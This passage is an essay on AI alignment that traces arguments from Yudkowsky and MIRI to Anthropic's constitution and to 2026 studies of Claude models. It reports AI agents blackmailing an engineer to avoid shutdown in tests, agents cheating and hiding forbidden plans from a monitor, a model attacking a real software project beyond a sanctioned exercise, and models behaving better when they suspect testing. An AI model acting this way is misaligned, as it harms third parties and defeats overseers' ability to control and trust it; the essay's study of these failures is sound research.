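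Loosemore's description of AI was closer than his opponents' to what engineers went on to build, since a neural network is much more like his swarm than like a logic engine. But understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it. The seven billion humans he uses as examples include murderers, most of whom understand that their victims want to live.

### What did language models refute?

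In an old parable of Yudkowsky's, a child whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks a genie to get her far from its centre, and the genie throws her out. In 2017 Nate Soares of MIRI used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, and called it a fairly realistic picture of AI. By 2023, GPT-4 could give a sensible answer when asked about either case.

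Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that MIRI should think alignment easier than it had before because of GPT-4. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but he thought it had described two hard problems. The first was to obtain a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and the second was to make an AI pursue what that function favours. GPT-4 seemed well on the way to solving the first, because people could describe an outcome to it and read its verdict, whereas a superintelligence that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent.

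Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had thought predicting what people will approve of was the easy part. He said the hard part was getting human values into an AI's preferences, and the complexity of those values mattered because so much detail had to go in. Another participant compared consulting GPT-4 to a program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers what is good. Such a program is very short and has access to human values, but nobody would say it solves any part of alignment.

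Another participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own. Someone else thought language models did care about people's preferences, but not robustly. Robust care would have to persist in unfamiliar situations, under determined attempts to talk the model out of it, and after the model gained much more power. This version of the dispute is the most useful because researchers can test at least the first two conditions.

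Barnett was right about what MIRI had written. In its 2017 agenda, MIRI called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. Language models removed much of that difficulty, and earlier than MIRI had expected. But MIRI also wrote that understanding a goal is not enough to make a machine pursue it. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway.

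The telephone comparison has held up less well. A company can't phone a stranger millions of times while it trains a model, but it can have one language model judge and rewrite the examples that train another. Knowledge of human values is now used in training, which makes it more useful than the comparison suggests, but this doesn't guarantee that the trained model will act on those values.

### A constitution for Claude

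Anthropic tries to shape its Claude models with a constitution, a long document in ordinary English about how Claude should act and why. Parts of it closely resemble *Creating Friendly AI*:

| Yudkowsky's 2001 design | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- |
| The AI learns the reasons behind its programmers' judgments | Anthropic explains the reasons for most of what it asks |
| A few ethical injunctions allow no exceptions | A short list of absolute prohibitions, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction |
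| A young AI does not hide its thoughts from its programmers | Claude gives very high priority to not undermining human oversight |
| The stated goals are evidence about the right goals and may be wrong | Anthropic expects parts of the document to prove mistaken and plans to revise it |

The last similarity was important to Yudkowsky, who told Hibbard in 2003 that a friendly AI needed the human capacity for moral improvement, "not a morality frozen in time".

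The main difference is how the text is supposed to affect the machine. Yudkowsky's AI would have reasoned explicitly about its goals. Anthropic uses language models to write many documents and stories based on the constitution, and trains Claude on them before its other safety training, but nothing in the code makes Claude consult the constitution before it acts.

A model could therefore learn to recite the constitution without following it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to behave better in a test of blackmail, which suggests that they had learned more than its wording. But the models answered "what does Claude think?" differently from "what do you think?", and the difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. A model can apparently know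 what Claude is supposed to believe without fully adopting those beliefs.

Anthropic also departs from Yudkowsky's advice about timing. He told Hibbard that a young friendly AI should not be "meddling in the real world at all". Anthropic sells each generation of Claude to the public while still working out how to train the next one better.

### Evidence that training can change conduct

Kutasov and colleagues trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on different sets of examples and measured how often each copy misbehaved in fictional tests. In these tests, the model works as an agent and has a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

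| Extra training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar temptations, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last training set, a user describes a difficult situation and the model explains what would be right. The model faces no temptation and has no tools. Learning to give good advice changed how the model itself acted, and it took about 1/28 as much text as the most successful direct training. This is the best evidence so far that knowledge of right and wrong can come to govern how a model acts.

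The quality of the reasoning mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution more closely, and misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers skipped that step. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. Such gains persisted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

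Direct training on temptations reduced misconduct on the test it imitated but did little for conduct in broader audits, so it could make a model look safer than it was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had training of this kind and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cover only some kinds of misconduct and that the methods may not work as well on more capable models.

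*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten failures in small open models. Researchers already know how to measure these failures, which include deception, flattery and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to two days proposing methods, training the model for about half an hour at a time and comparing results. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behaviour or see the test questions.

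For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score for deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 40 out of 100 would reach 91 with the agents' improvement and 52 with the human researchers'.

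The comparison with humans favors the agents because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The repairs also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, including deception. The check for lost ability could miss drops of that size.

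Chen and colleagues also tried a task closer to the one AI companies face. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score in a behavioural audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If this continues to work, each generation of models could help align the next.

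The agents doing the repairs were not fully trustworthy themselves. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not notice it.

### Evidence that knowledge is not enough

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. It gave them open internet access and turned off some safety filters (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Some agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. The institute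 said no harm resulted.

AISI published a follow-up in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when they asked the model separately about attacking such a target, it often answered that this would be harmful.

Mythos 5 therefore attacked even though it had the relevant knowledge. This counts against Hibbard and Loosemore, who both argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not make such a mistake. Why the model attacked is less clear. It may have been too focused on the task to consider the harm, or it may not have believed that the target was real. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore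 come from models behaving better when they think they are being tested.

The same suspicion makes safety training harder to judge. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods carried over to new situations and others did not, so engineers have to test which ones do. The results are harder to trust when a model recognises the tests.

### Are trained machines harder to make friendly?

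Yudkowsky and Soares drew a pessimistic conclusion from the change in technology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they wrote that companies grow AI systems rather than craft them. Their argument is roughly this:

1. Engineers choose a training procedure, which then sets billions of numbers. Nobody can read a system's goals from those numbers or write new goals into them.
2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same good behaviour during training.
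3. Once the system is more intelligent and has new options, those motives will lead to different actions, and few of them will be what its makers wanted.
4. A superintelligence with such motives would have no reason to keep people alive, and nobody would get a second chance to train it.

Their main comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness. People then invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. In the same way, a chatbot trained to delight its users might come to prefer artificial conversation partners who are easier to delight.

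If this is right, the programme did assume the wrong kind of machine, but that mistake made the problem look easier than it is, because a designed AI would at least have had a place to put the right goal.

The second step has good support. Sonnet 4.5 avoided misbehaving in the tests it had trained for but was less reliable elsewhere, as we would expect if several sets of motives fit the same training. The third step is more doubtful. Engineers, unlike evolution, can explain the reasons for a behaviour, inspect the results and try again a week later. Training that explained the reasons carried over to new situations far better than training on examples of good behaviour alone. Plain language therefore gives engineers a way to influence a machine's motives that Yudkowsky did not have in 2001, although they can't check exactly how those motives have changed.

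The fourth step depends on how much power the system has and what it is for. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that strange motives would be dangerous in a machine that pursued its own long-term plans for the world, but it recommends building systems that follow instructions safely instead. The most important motive in such a system is a refusal to consider rogue actions, and its other motives could be rather odd without doing much harm.

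A reliable refusal is a much easier target than a complete and accurate copy of human values, and it doesn't require anyone to settle what humanity would want after long reflection. But Mythos 5 did not refuse reliably in July 2026. Later models have done better in the replays, though researchers can't yet tell how much of the improvement is due to the models suspecting a test. Until they can, nobody can say how close engineers are to producing a model that refuses reliably.
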